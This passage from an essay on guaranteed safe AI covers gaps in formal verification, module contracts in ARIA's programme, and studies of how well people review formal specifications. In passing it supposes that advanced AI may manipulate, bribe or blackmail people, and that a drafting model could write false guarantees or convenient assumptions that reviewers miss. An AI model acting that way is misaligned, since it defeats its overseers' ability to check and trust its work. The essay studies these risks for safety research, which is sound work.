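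The last three bugs were in the verification tools, two of which could accept incorrect programs. Proof checkers can also accept incorrect proofs. According to Openwall (2026), a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker in July 2026.

When the study appeared, the developers had fixed two of the eleven shim-layer bugs and had fixed or confirmed nearly all 16 bugs overall. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere.

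An April 2026 case is closer to guaranteed safe AI because AI agents wrote both the program and the proofs. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent, Claude, tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on many damaged or random inputs. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude found two faults after 105 million runs over about 19 hours.

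One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but the processor keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the sum. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves just 23 bytes, then copies in as much data as the file contains, overwriting the memory beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by declaring a huge size. When the account appeared, every version of Lean 4 had the bug, and developers had proposed a fix.

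The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for opening archives. This code allocates memory based on the size stated in the file without checking it, so a false size crashes the program. The agents had proved no theorems about this code. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not files made by an attacker.

### Kinds of omission

The omissions in these cases fall into five kinds, and each could occur at the tank.

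| Kind of omission | At the tank | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effect | Silt narrows the drain, so that less than 8 units leave each minute | Rowhammer |
| Timing | The valve takes three minutes to open | Spectre |
| Unverified neighbouring code | The program that reads the sensor freezes and repeats its last value | lean-zip's archive reader, CompCert's front end |
| Misdescribed interface | The sensor reports the average level over ten minutes, not the current level | Verdi's partial network reads, CompCert's hardware model |
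| Adversary with unmodelled powers | Someone sends the controller a recording of yesterday's readings | The hostile computers in QBFT, the blockchain protocol that Goldweber and colleagues examined |

Some cases fit more than one kind. Spectre requires both a processor that leaves traces in timing and an adversary who can measure time. KRACK mostly came from a misdescribed interface between a handshake that could reset nonces and an encryption method that required them never to repeat. The 2005 model already included the attacker's ability to block and replay messages.

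Engineers can verify unverified code, as CompCert's developers did, and test a doubtful interface, because they know where both are. Physical effects and adversaries are harder to deal with because there is no list of places to look. In every case, somebody found the fault by running the real system, attacking it or reading its code. The software checks for weak specifications would not have exposed Rowhammer or a slow valve.

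### How well the verified parts held

The studies that found these failures also found evidence that verification works. Regehr's team spent six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in how the three systems implement their protocols, which are notoriously difficult to program, and found none. They found many such mistakes in unverified systems, even mature ones. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no shim-layer bugs. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in lean-zip's verified code.

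Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* supports the same conclusion. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial reason to stress what proofs miss. It reports faults in programs that implement Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. But it estimates that building such programs without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs.

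The most demanding test took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA-funded programme that Fisher and colleagues describe. Professional hackers first had six weeks of access to each of the programme's vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to a quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator and fly it themselves. The researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software with formal methods and proved, among other things, that it ignores every message that isn't properly authenticated. The hackers got six more weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

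In the next phase the researchers ran seL4 on one of the quadcopter's computers and put an unverified camera program in its own compartment. They gave the hackers full control of that compartment. During a flight the hackers destroyed the camera program, but they couldn't get out of the compartment, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. Tests on a Boeing helicopter also ended without a break-in.

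HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out physical attacks, so the hackers could look for only some of the five kinds of omission. The tests also came before researchers disclosed Spectre. But the programme shows that engineers can choose what to verify so that the rest can fail without much harm. The HACMS engineers verified the compartments and the flight-critical code, but not the camera program.

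Guaranteed safe AI can probably use the same approach for software, so ARIA's move towards verified software and hardware makes good sense. Power grids and cities are harder. The 16 bugs in the three distributed systems were in interface code, specifications and tools that typically amounted to a few hundred lines, and Fonseca and colleagues could write tests for those places that detected 13 of them. The interface between a model of a grid and the grid itself includes every power line, transformer, storm and operator, and nobody can isolate the unmodelled part.

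### Carrying the proof down to physics

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to remove such gaps by extending proofs to the hardware. They propose "provably compliant hardware", physical devices that provably meet a formal specification. A compliant processor would run only programs that carry a proof of their own compliance. If its sensors for temperature, fields, acceleration and pressure detected tampering, it would erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attack.

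They take seriously the danger that a chip may differ from its design. In one published attack, a dishonest manufacturer adds a hidden capacitor, which a rare instruction charges a little each time it runs. Once the capacitor is full, it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would not cover the capacitor, so they call for protected manufacturing and for designs that inspectors can examine. They argue that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that the central mathematical task is to bound the error of that approximation.

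A physical model that included charge leakage between memory rows would have exposed Rowhammer at the design stage instead of in an attack. Treating a memory cell as a simple bit is a good approximation only while its neighbours are read fewer than some number N times between refreshes. A proof using the fuller model could not succeed without a condition of this kind, so engineers would have had to find N and build a memory controller that enforces the limit.

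But a modeller has to include the leakage in the physical model. The laws of electromagnetism cover it, yet no one can compute with every atom of a chip, so the modeller chooses which effects to keep and which to bound. The result also depends on facts the laws don't supply, such as the chip's exact geometry, its impurities and its wear from age and heat. Measurements can provide these for one chip, but a manufacturer would need limits that hold for millions.

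Some omissions concern specifications or people rather than physics. A complete model of a phone's hardware and software would have included the second installation of the Wi-Fi key, but a proof attempt would still have succeeded if the specification had required only that the key remain secret. The attempt would have failed and exposed KRACK only if the specification had required that the attacker learn nothing about the packets. Staff can also hand over a valid password, and the hardware then works exactly as specified. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines to enforce the rules partly because they expect advanced AI systems to manipulate, bribe and blackmail people, but people would still write those rules and hold some of the credentials.

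They argue that this path is necessary using Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way. This is right for systems that satisfy the axioms, although the violation could occur in a system that the axioms permit other than the one in use. The theorem guarantees nothing about systems for which the axioms are false. Before 2014, for example, someone could have proved that a program's reads leave other memory unchanged, even though reads could change other memory on some hardware.

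Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises a different worry, that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems the least serious of the difficulties, since the faults in this section all involved physics that scientists understood well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in effect that today's best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears to have no bearing on present AI systems. They would add to the specification a requirement that the system never leave those domains.

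### When an AI writes the model

A drafting model could make several of these omissions less likely. Its training data includes accounts of slow valves, silted drains and Rowhammer, and it can check every part of a system for all five kinds of omission. The engineer who modelled the tank may never have worked with motorized valves. For this purpose, the drafting model doesn't have to be right about which effects matter, because the only harm from a needless entry on the list is the time spent dismissing it.

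The drafting model also doesn't need to know the exact size of an effect. It can allow the valve any delay up to D minutes, which over-approximates the real valve as long as D is large enough. The calculation from the start of the section gives a threshold of T = 95 − 5(D + 1), so the controller must open the drain at 75 for a delay of up to 3 minutes and at 40 for up to 10 minutes. If the drafting model allows 18 minutes, the threshold is 0, so the drain never shuts and the tank is useless. Including more effects makes the guarantee sounder but the system less useful, so somebody has to decide how much caution each effect deserves.

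A long list of assumptions is hard to review in full. If a drafting model states 50,000 assumptions about a power grid and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes about 40 working weeks. The reviewers would probably read only a sample, and could miss a wrong assumption about one type of valve. seL4 had the opposite problem, because a few words about correct hardware replaced thousands of detailed statements. People can't see what the model has left out from either a very short list or a very long one. KRACK showed that each piece can be sound by itself while the combination is not, so the reviewers would also have to consider how the assumptions interact.

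The published record can mislead a drafting model as well. For 14 years the literature on the Wi-Fi handshake contained a correct proof and no attack. An AI system that learned from those texts would have had good reason to describe the handshake as secure and to leave out what happens when the third message arrives twice. The researchers who wrote the texts missed this too. Vanhoef noticed the problem because he asked an odd question about a particular piece of code he was looking at.

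AI systems can also try unusual inputs quickly when they have something to test. Claude ran 16 fuzzing programs against lean-zip at once and found the faults in one night. This was possible because crashing a copy of a program does no harm. Nobody can run a power grid to failure 105 million times, and a simulated grid with the same omissions as the world model would not reveal the failures those omissions cause.

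## World models built from separately audited modules

A model of a power grid with 50,000 assumptions is too large for anyone to read carefully, but an engineer can read a model of one transformer. ARIA's programme would therefore have separate teams audit separate modules, and mathematicians would prove once and for all that the rules for joining modules preserve safety. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted modules to fit together even when they come from different fields.

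### Module contracts

A module contract states what a module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The water tank's contract assumes that at most 5 units of water arrive each minute and that the open drain removes 8. It guarantees that if the water level starts at or below 95, it never exceeds 95.

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli described this method, assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the claim that module M guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. The simplest rule joins two modules in a row:

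if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨C⟩

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system in which both modules run together. Suppose M₁ is a gate upstream of the tank. As long as the river stays below its banks (A), the gate lets through at most 5 units a minute (B). The tank, M₂, keeps its level at or below 95 (C) as long as B holds. It follows from the rule that the level stays at or below 95 as long as the river stays below its banks. The tank's auditor needs to know only B about the gate.

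The Wi-Fi proofs lacked this match between guarantee and assumption, because the handshake proof did not cover the reuse of nonces.

The rule also saves computation. Ten tanks with 100 possible levels each have 10²⁰ joint states, too many for a computer to check one by one. Checking each tank separately means checking only 1,000 states in total.

### Contracts that depend on each other

Modules often influence each other. Suppose that two power stations each need electricity from the other to run their cooling pumps. Under one contract, station A runs as long as station B does, and under the other, station B runs as long as station A does. Concluding from these contracts that both stations run would be circular, because each contract guarantees something only while the other station is running. Both contracts also hold when both stations are shut down.

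The usual fix puts a time step between the assumption and the guarantee. Each contract now guarantees that if the other station runs in minute t, this one runs in minute t + 1. If both run in minute 0, both run in minute 1, then in minute 2, and so on. Unlike the circular argument, this one uses the facts that both stations were running at the start and that a failure at one takes at least a minute to reach the other.

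The definition of a module used by Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, already contains such a delay. A module in state s receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i), and shows its surroundings an output v(s). Let φ describe the safe states, α the inputs that the module assumes, and γ the outputs that it guarantees. The module meets its contract if

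φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

The first line means that a safe state and an acceptable input lead to a safe next state. The second means that a safe state produces an acceptable output. Since the output depends on the present state and not on the present input, no guarantee can depend on itself within a single step. If all modules start in safe states and every output satisfies the assumptions of the modules that receive it, all of them stay safe, even when the connections form loops.

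The fix requires a real delay in how modules affect one another. Voltages across a grid adjust to one another almost instantly, so a modeller would have to either justify a very short time step or treat the whole electrical network as one module, which would bring back the problem that modules were meant to solve.

### The mathematics of joining modules

ARIA funds 22 theory projects, including one by David Jaz Myers on categorical systems theory and one by Matteo Capucci on the logic of specifications. Category theory is the mathematical study of how things combine, largely regardless of what they are made of. It appeals to ARIA because a single theorem about combination can apply to circuits, epidemics and software. Ammann hopes for something like the 1970 relational model, the theory behind most of today's databases, but for uncertain knowledge that AI agents assemble from parts.

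Her reading list includes CatColab, a program from the Topos Institute that lets several people build formal models together. A shared formal language lets software reject some bad connections, such as a wire that carries a temperature into an input meant for a flow, but the software can't detect a wire that somebody forgot to draw.

Capucci and Myers treat the wiring diagram that connects the modules as a mathematical object that can itself satisfy a contract. It does so if two implications hold:

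- The guarantees of the inner modules imply the guarantee of the whole system.
- The guarantees of the inner modules, together with what the whole system assumes about the outside world, imply every inner module's assumptions.

If the wiring and all the modules meet their contracts, the whole system meets its contract too, and nobody has to look inside the modules again. Similarly, if a simplified model meets its contract and correctly tracks a more detailed model, the detailed model meets a matching contract. Auditors could therefore read the simplified model instead, provided someone had proved that it tracks the detailed one.

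The result named in the paper's title concerns Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall until a system comes to rest. Roughly, engineers can combine the Lyapunov functions of two connected systems into one for the whole system, as long as the connection leaves enough slack.

A small example shows what slack means. Let x measure how far a power grid is from its normal state, y how far a city's water pumps are from theirs, and a the size of any outside disturbance. The grid affects the pumps, but the pumps don't affect the grid. Suppose that two teams have proved one inequality each:

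rate of change of x² ≤ −x² + a²

rate of change of y² ≤ −y² + x²

Adding the two bounds shows that x² + y² changes at a rate of at most −y² + a². The x² terms cancel, so this bound doesn't show that the grid's deviation shrinks. Doubling the grid's bound before adding shows that 2x² + y² changes at a rate of at most −x² − y² + 2a². This total falls whenever x² + y² is greater than 2a², which proves, without analysing the grid and the pumps together, that both systems settle once the disturbance stops.

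Slack can run out when two systems influence each other. Suppose the pumps also disturb the grid, and each system adds twice the square of its own deviation to the other's rate of change. To make a weighted total fall, the grid's weight would have to be more than twice the pumps' weight and the pumps' weight more than twice the grid's, which is impossible. Although each system settles by itself, together they may push each other further from normal. An auditor who read either module alone would find nothing wrong, but the check on the wiring would fail.

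Control theorists already knew that stable systems connected in series can be stable together. Capucci and Myers contribute a general algebra in which this fact and the contract rule for safe states have nearly the same form. Their algebra partly answers a question that Dalrymple listed among the programme's early problems, whether safety proofs of components can yield a safety proof of the whole. The paper doesn't yet cover requirements about whole histories, such as a requirement that every alarm eventually gets a response, and it leaves practical software to future work.

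### A lockdown and a power grid

In Dalrymple's example of connected models, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. The epidemic module outputs which regions are in lockdown, but the grid module takes demand in megawatts as its input, so somebody has to write the link that converts one into the other.

Suppose the grid module's contract assumes that a lockdown shifts demand by at most 2,000 megawatts, and the epidemic module guarantees that at most 10 million people enter lockdown at once. If every million people shift demand by 100 megawatts, the largest possible shift is 1,000 megawatts, which is within the grid contract's limit, but at 300 megawatts per million it is 3,000, which exceeds it. A program can do this arithmetic, but the figure of 100 or 300 has to come from evidence about how people use electricity when they can't leave home.

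The link is therefore a small world model of its own. Epidemiologists would audit the epidemic module and engineers the grid module. Reviewers can see that the link exists, but it belongs to neither field. Before 2020 there was also hardly any data on national lockdowns, so a drafting model would have had to guess the figure by extrapolating from holidays and weekends.

### Two tanks and one pipe

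Leaving out a link between modules is worse than modelling it wrongly. Suppose a town has two water tanks, each with the familiar controller. A separate team audits each tank, assumes that the open drain removes 8 units a minute, and proves that the level never exceeds 95. Both proofs are correct, and an engineer who tests either drain while the other is shut measures exactly 8.

But both drains empty into the same pipe, which carries at most 8 units a minute. On a wet day both controllers open their drains, and each tank gains 5 units a minute but loses only 4, so its level rises by 1 unit a minute. A tank that starts at 95 is full after five minutes and overflows in the sixth.

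If the wiring diagram shows no connection between the tanks, the rules combine them into what Capucci and Myers call the parallel product, in which the tanks run side by side without interacting. Their theorem then gives a valid proof that neither tank exceeds 95, because it applies to the wiring diagram, which has no pipe. Every local audit passes because each tank's model is correct about that tank on its own.

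To catch the problem, the contract must state the drain's rate as an assumption about the outside world, not as a fact about the tank. Some other module then has to guarantee it. The way in which the software combines the statements also matters:

| Tank contract | Pipe contract | How the software combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drain removes 8 | None | Nothing to compare | Accepts, although the tanks can overflow |
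| Assumes that the outlet takes 8 | Takes at most 8 in total | Adds all the statements as premises | Accepts, because the premises contradict each other whenever both drains are open |
| Assumes that the outlet takes 8 | Takes at most 8 in total | Requires the pipe's guarantee to imply both tanks' assumptions | Rejects, because 8 + 8 is more than 8 |
| Assumes that the outlet takes at least 5 | Takes at least 5 from each tank, 10 in total | Requires the same implication | Accepts, and neither level exceeds 95 |

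In the second row, the contradiction removes every history in which both drains are open, so the proof covers only histories with at most one drain open. Contradictory inflow limits in a single model cause the same defect, but here neither team wrote a contradiction, and it appears only when somebody combines the contracts.

The last row shows why a contract should assume as little as possible. An open drain that removes at least 5 units a minute stops the level from rising, since at most 5 arrive. The original contract assumed 8 because the drain happened to remove that much. With the weaker assumption, the town needs a pipe of capacity 10 instead of 16. No change to the controllers would make a pipe of capacity 8 sufficient, because up to 10 units a minute can flow into the two tanks together.

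None of this helps if nobody writes a contract for the pipe. A useful rule would require every unit of water leaving one module to enter another. Software could then reject a wiring diagram with unconnected drains, and the modeller would discover the shared pipe when connecting them. The same rule would have exposed the road that floods when the drain stays open. This kind of rule works for conserved quantities such as water and electric charge, but it would not reveal that both controllers depend on the same maintenance crew, or that one software update can disable both.

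Probabilities make missing links harder to notice. Suppose each tank's contract allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in a million. If one kind of storm causes both failures, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Capucci and Myers's parallel product for random systems multiplies the probabilities, which is right only for systems that share no cause.

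### Ariane 5

A module can also fail when someone reuses it in a different system. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, according to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The software in the units that measured the rocket's orientation came from the earlier Ariane 4.

According to BTW Media, a function in this software converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's sideways motion into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large. The unit was specified to shut down after such an error, and the backup unit was identical, so both failed almost together. Ariane 5 didn't need this function after lift-off, but engineers had kept the Ariane 4 timing so that it would be the same on both rockets.

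In contract terms, the function assumed that the number would fit into 16 bits, which was no longer true once the rocket changed. Checking the assumption would have required Ariane 5's trajectory, which the specification of the measuring units left out. System tests might have exposed the fault, but they used simulated outputs in place of the real units, so they relied on the module's guarantee without checking its assumption.

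ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for a complete test before every mission, with as much real equipment and realistic data as possible. A modular world model would need a similar test of the assembled system. Ammann wants organizations to share verified components so that one team can build on another's work. But each reuse puts a component in a new setting, and its good record in the old one is little evidence that its unwritten assumptions still hold.

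### A game model made of small programs

The most developed example of an AI-written modular world model comes from video games. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames from a game, and the language model wrote many short Python programs. In one program, a player who stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing moves at a velocity of −1. In another, a player who presses the jump button on a platform moves upward at a speed of 6.

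The world model combines the programs by multiplying their predictions:

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Here pᵢ is the prediction of program i, and θᵢ is its weight, which a separate procedure fits to the recording. The procedure deletes programs whose weight falls below 0.01, so a program that predicts badly drops out without anyone needing to find its mistake.

Breaking the model into parts helped the AI write it. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, the combined model has more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, which writes the whole model as one program, produced fewer than 100 lines, and its model let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

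The parts are also easy to read. Someone who knows the game can judge the conveyor-belt program in a minute without looking at any other program. However, the model's prediction also depends on the weights, so even a reader who understands every program has to calculate the result where several disagree. The programs have conditions, such as "if the player touches the belt", but no contracts, so no program guarantees anything that another can rely on. The model needs 4,000 lines to describe part of a 1980s video game, and a model of a city would be far longer.

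The programs transferred well to a rearranged version of Montezuma's Revenge with more enemies and ladders, even though the researchers provided no recording of it. A planner that used the model reached the goal in 4 of 9 attempts, compared with 5 of 9 in the original game. However, the model predicted the next observation exactly in only 31 per cent of random test frames from the original game and 43 per cent from the new version. A game planner can tolerate these errors because it checks the screen again and replans, but a proof about thousands of future steps can't be corrected with new observations along the way.

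The researchers had the language model add constraints that exclude impossible combinations, such as a player who is on a rope but not in line with it. Without these constraints, the accuracy of the next prediction hardly changed, but the planner succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts on each version. Single-step accuracy, the easiest thing to measure, was a poor guide to whether the assembled model worked.

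To keep the calculation manageable, PoE-World also treats the features of different objects as independent once the past is known. A model of the two tanks built this way could learn that each drain carries from 0 to 8 units a minute and then predict 8 from both at once. A constraint on the total would rule that out, but only if the language model proposed one.

### How much auditing remains

Modules help most when the world model changes. If a drafting model rewrites the gate upstream of the tank and the new version still meets the old contract, nobody has to audit the tank again. Ammann wants a database that stores a change only if it comes with the required proofs and that identifies the violated constraint when two changes conflict. With contracts in the database, a stronger assumption in one module would immediately show up as a conflict with its neighbours.

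This also limits what a drafting model can gain from convenient assumptions. An inflow limit of 5 is one line among thousands in a single large model, but in a modular model either another module guarantees the limit or it appears on the list of the whole system's assumptions about the outside world. People can concentrate on that list, on the links between fields, and on whether each physical module matches its real counterpart, which is much less to check than the full model. A drafting model could still put a false guarantee in the neighbouring module.

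The search for missing links doesn't shrink in the same way. A model with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs, and a reviewer who spent one minute checking whether each pair might interact would need about four working years. Checking pairs would also miss some interactions among three modules. For example, a pipe of capacity 10 is adequate for any two of the town's tanks but not for three. The model has about 166 million groups of three.

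Reviewers would skip most of these combinations, since few modules in one city have anything to do with a transformer in another. To decide which to skip, they need to know what the modeled systems physically share, such as pipes, weather, suppliers and staff. An AI system could suggest possible connections far faster than people can, but one that had also drafted the modules would probably overlook the same ones again.

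## Human review and readable formal languages

The safeguards described so far leave people to judge questions such as whether a definition of "harmed" is right, whether an inflow limit is true, and whether a pipe is missing from a wiring diagram. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI accept this and rely on human review. Review can work only if reviewers can tell what a formal model or specification allows. The few experiments on this ability have had discouraging results, but they also suggest ways to make reviewing easier.

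### What proponents ask of reviewers

In the gatekeeper workflow, teams of people audit the world model and every patch to it. Dalrymple concluded in his first thesis that the modelling language must therefore be understandable to people as well as precise enough for proofs.

These demands on the language conflict with ARIA's aim of having one framework that covers many kinds of mathematics. A model of a power grid alone may need differential equations for the voltages, random processes for the weather and flow diagrams for the fuel supply. Dalrymple also wanted people and AI systems to be able to define the kinds of things the world contains as they need them, rather than have engineers decide on them in advance. He cited the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the world is too complex for people to build their own ways of thinking about it into an AI system.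 A language this general is very abstract, and would be hard for grid engineers to read because few of them know category theory.

Dalrymple proposes an interface that lets experts who aren't mathematicians develop and refine models in their own fields. Reviewers would then read what the interface displays, which may differ from the underlying formula. The display software would therefore become part of the trusted base, like the printing code of a proof assistant.

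### The tools ARIA is paying for

In February 2025, ARIA issued a call for proposals offering £14.2 million to between three and six teams to build the interfaces and the software behind them. ARIA asked for tools that help experts audit, review and edit models, revise specifications after a counterexample, and inspect sample trajectories (individual histories that the model allows). The interface projects run for 30 months, and ARIA decides after 12 months whether to continue each one.

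By May 2026 the tools had become more important to the programme, because Ammann now expected a small human team to audit the output of a much larger fleet of AI agents. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, direct their attention to where it is most needed, and let them see where a particular choice came from. For the water tank, an inflow limit of 5 looks harmless, but a reviewer who sees that it comes from ten years of records in a dry region will probably question it. She also wants elicitation tools, which help people put into words what they know but have never written down.

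The software company HASH leads this part of the programme, and its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, described its work in May 2026. One of its tools, Petrinaut, is a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place when certain conditions hold. A reviewer could see water build up in a tank by watching tokens that represent units of water, without reading an equation. HASH is also exploring how people and AI agents can write and audit formal models together, and it is testing ARIA's methods with companies in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains.

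Vilkinsons's account includes no figures on whether reviewers find more mistakes with these tools, and ARIA doesn't request any in its call. ARIA measures the interfaces' success by reviews from the programme's other teams, who rate how relevant and useful the features are and how well they perform. These ratings will show whether people like the tools, but a reviewer may be satisfied with a tool without knowing they have missed a mistake.

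### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating what a system must do over time. G means "always", F means "at some point", and the small numbers give the period. With time in minutes and h for the level of the water tank, G₀₋₆₀(h ≤ 95) means that the level stays at or below 95 for the next hour. F₀₋₆₀(h ≤ 95) means only that it is at or below 95 at some moment in that hour. The operators can also be combined:

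- F₀₋₆₀ G₀₋₁₀ (h ≤ 80): at some moment in the next hour, a ten-minute period begins in which the level stays at or below 80.
- G₀₋₆₀ F₀₋₁₀ (h ≤ 80): at every moment in the next hour, the level will be at or below 80 at some point within ten minutes.

Both look like limits on the level, but both would let it pass 95 for a few minutes. Even someone who knows what every symbol means could miss this.

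In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people notice such things. The researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers and some from formal methods research groups. Participants learned the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications each. Every specification constrained a blue team's moves in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players.

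For each specification the participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins the game, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan that satisfies it loses. They earned money for correct answers, with a bonus for the highest score.

On average, participants got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45 per cent. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33 per cent, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

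The participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. An auditor with the same bias would approve many of the bad drafts that the audit is meant to catch.

Several things that should have helped made little difference:

- **Format.** Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text, and some as decision trees, which many researchers consider easy to interpret by nature. The format had no significant effect on accuracy.
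- **Length.** The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and the longer ones were not significantly harder.
- **Expertise.** People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). They also tended to be overconfident.
- **Confidence.** Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so nobody could have used their confidence to decide which answers to check again.

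The experiment was in some ways harder on reviewers than a real audit would be, because most participants were new to the notation and all worked alone with no software to help them. ARIA's auditors would be experts in their own fields, working in teams with better tools and more time. But the game was far simpler than a power grid, and its longest specification had only 49 symbols.

The task was also narrower than an audit. Participants had to decide whether everything the specification accepts is a win, which is the specification condition S ⊆ G for a game whose rules define G exactly. A program could therefore have answered every question correctly. The experiment measured how well people work out the consequences of a formula, and software can do much of that work in ARIA's workflow.

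### Readable and understood

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers on temporal logic, published between 2012 and 2022, that mentioned interpretability or similar terms. They found 25 that claimed formal specifications are interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than their authors. These papers seem to use "interpretable" to mean that a specification is fairly short and that each of its symbols has a definite meaning. This makes a specification readable, but to understand it a person must also be able to tell which behaviours it allows.

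Earlier experiments, which Siu and colleagues summarize, show that people who can read a formal specification may still misinterpret it. Bollin and colleagues tested students learning the language Z in a formal specification course. The students were right 89 per cent of the time about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in Z and found that short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and that years of experience helped most.

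Vinter's team also found that when a specification referred to things in the real world, readers reasoned informally from what they knew about those things. This could be a serious problem for a specification that contains the words "harmed" and "DoNothing". Clear names like these make a formula easier to read, but a reviewer may rely on their own understanding of harm and never notice that the drafting model's definition leaves out lost crops.

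Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors by studying linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" but no time limits. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed it.

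The researchers ran four rounds over two years. The first two tested 90 and then 57 students in a university course on applied logic. The third tested 29 researchers who had all met LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly on formal methods. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, so that the researchers could tell a slip from a real misunderstanding. After the first round there were three kinds of task:

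1. Read a formula and say in English what it means.
2. Read an English sentence and write the formula.
3. Read a formula and a sequence of states, such as which of three coloured lights are on at each moment, and say whether the sequence satisfies the formula.

People made mistakes in all three, and the researchers in the third round made errors similar to the students'. Translating English into LTL caused the most errors. One source of confusion was the word "until". In LTL, "the drain is open until the level is below 80" requires the level to eventually fall below 80, which the English sentence doesn't clearly require. It also allows the drain to stay open afterwards, which most English speakers wouldn't expect.

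This partly favours the gatekeeper workflow, because the drafting model writes the formulas and people do the easier task of reading them. But auditing a specification takes more than paraphrasing it correctly. The capture-the-flag participants did not do significantly better on specifications that appeared as English text, so the difficulty probably lay in working out what the rules permit.

### Judging cases instead of formulas

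With TiCoder, programmers judge sample outputs instead of reading formulas. Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. TiCoder first proposes that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user agrees. It then proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], and the user says no. That answer removes every candidate program that repeats shared elements, without the user having to read any of them.

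TiCoder roughly doubled the share of AI-written code that developers judged correctly, to 84 per cent. It significantly reduced their mental effort, and most preferred working with it. The experiment was small and used benchmark problems with short inputs and outputs. Participants judged code instead of specifications, so the 84 per cent is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent in the capture-the-flag experiment. Still, the results suggest that people find it much easier to judge whether an outcome is acceptable than to deduce which outcomes a rule allows.

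The same approach could work for specifications. Software would look for a behaviour that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects, and the reviewers would decide which is right. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining candidates. If a draft has 500 points with two plausible readings each, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ candidate specifications, and the reviewers need at least 500 answers to choose one. At two minutes an answer, that takes about 17 hours, which is very little review for a model of a power grid.

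Real cases would often take longer to judge. A power grid trajectory contains thousands of quantities, and an expert might need a day to decide whether an unusual trajectory is acceptable. TiCoder also lets users answer that the right output is undefined. Many people would need that option for questions about harm, because they have no settled view.

Another advantage of verdicts on cases is that they remain usable when the text changes, whereas approval of the text lapses. TiCoder keeps the approved cases as tests of later versions. If Ammann's teams of people and AI agents keep revising a specification, software could check each new version against all the earlier verdicts, and people would need to review only the behaviours that no verdict covers.

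### How much there is to review

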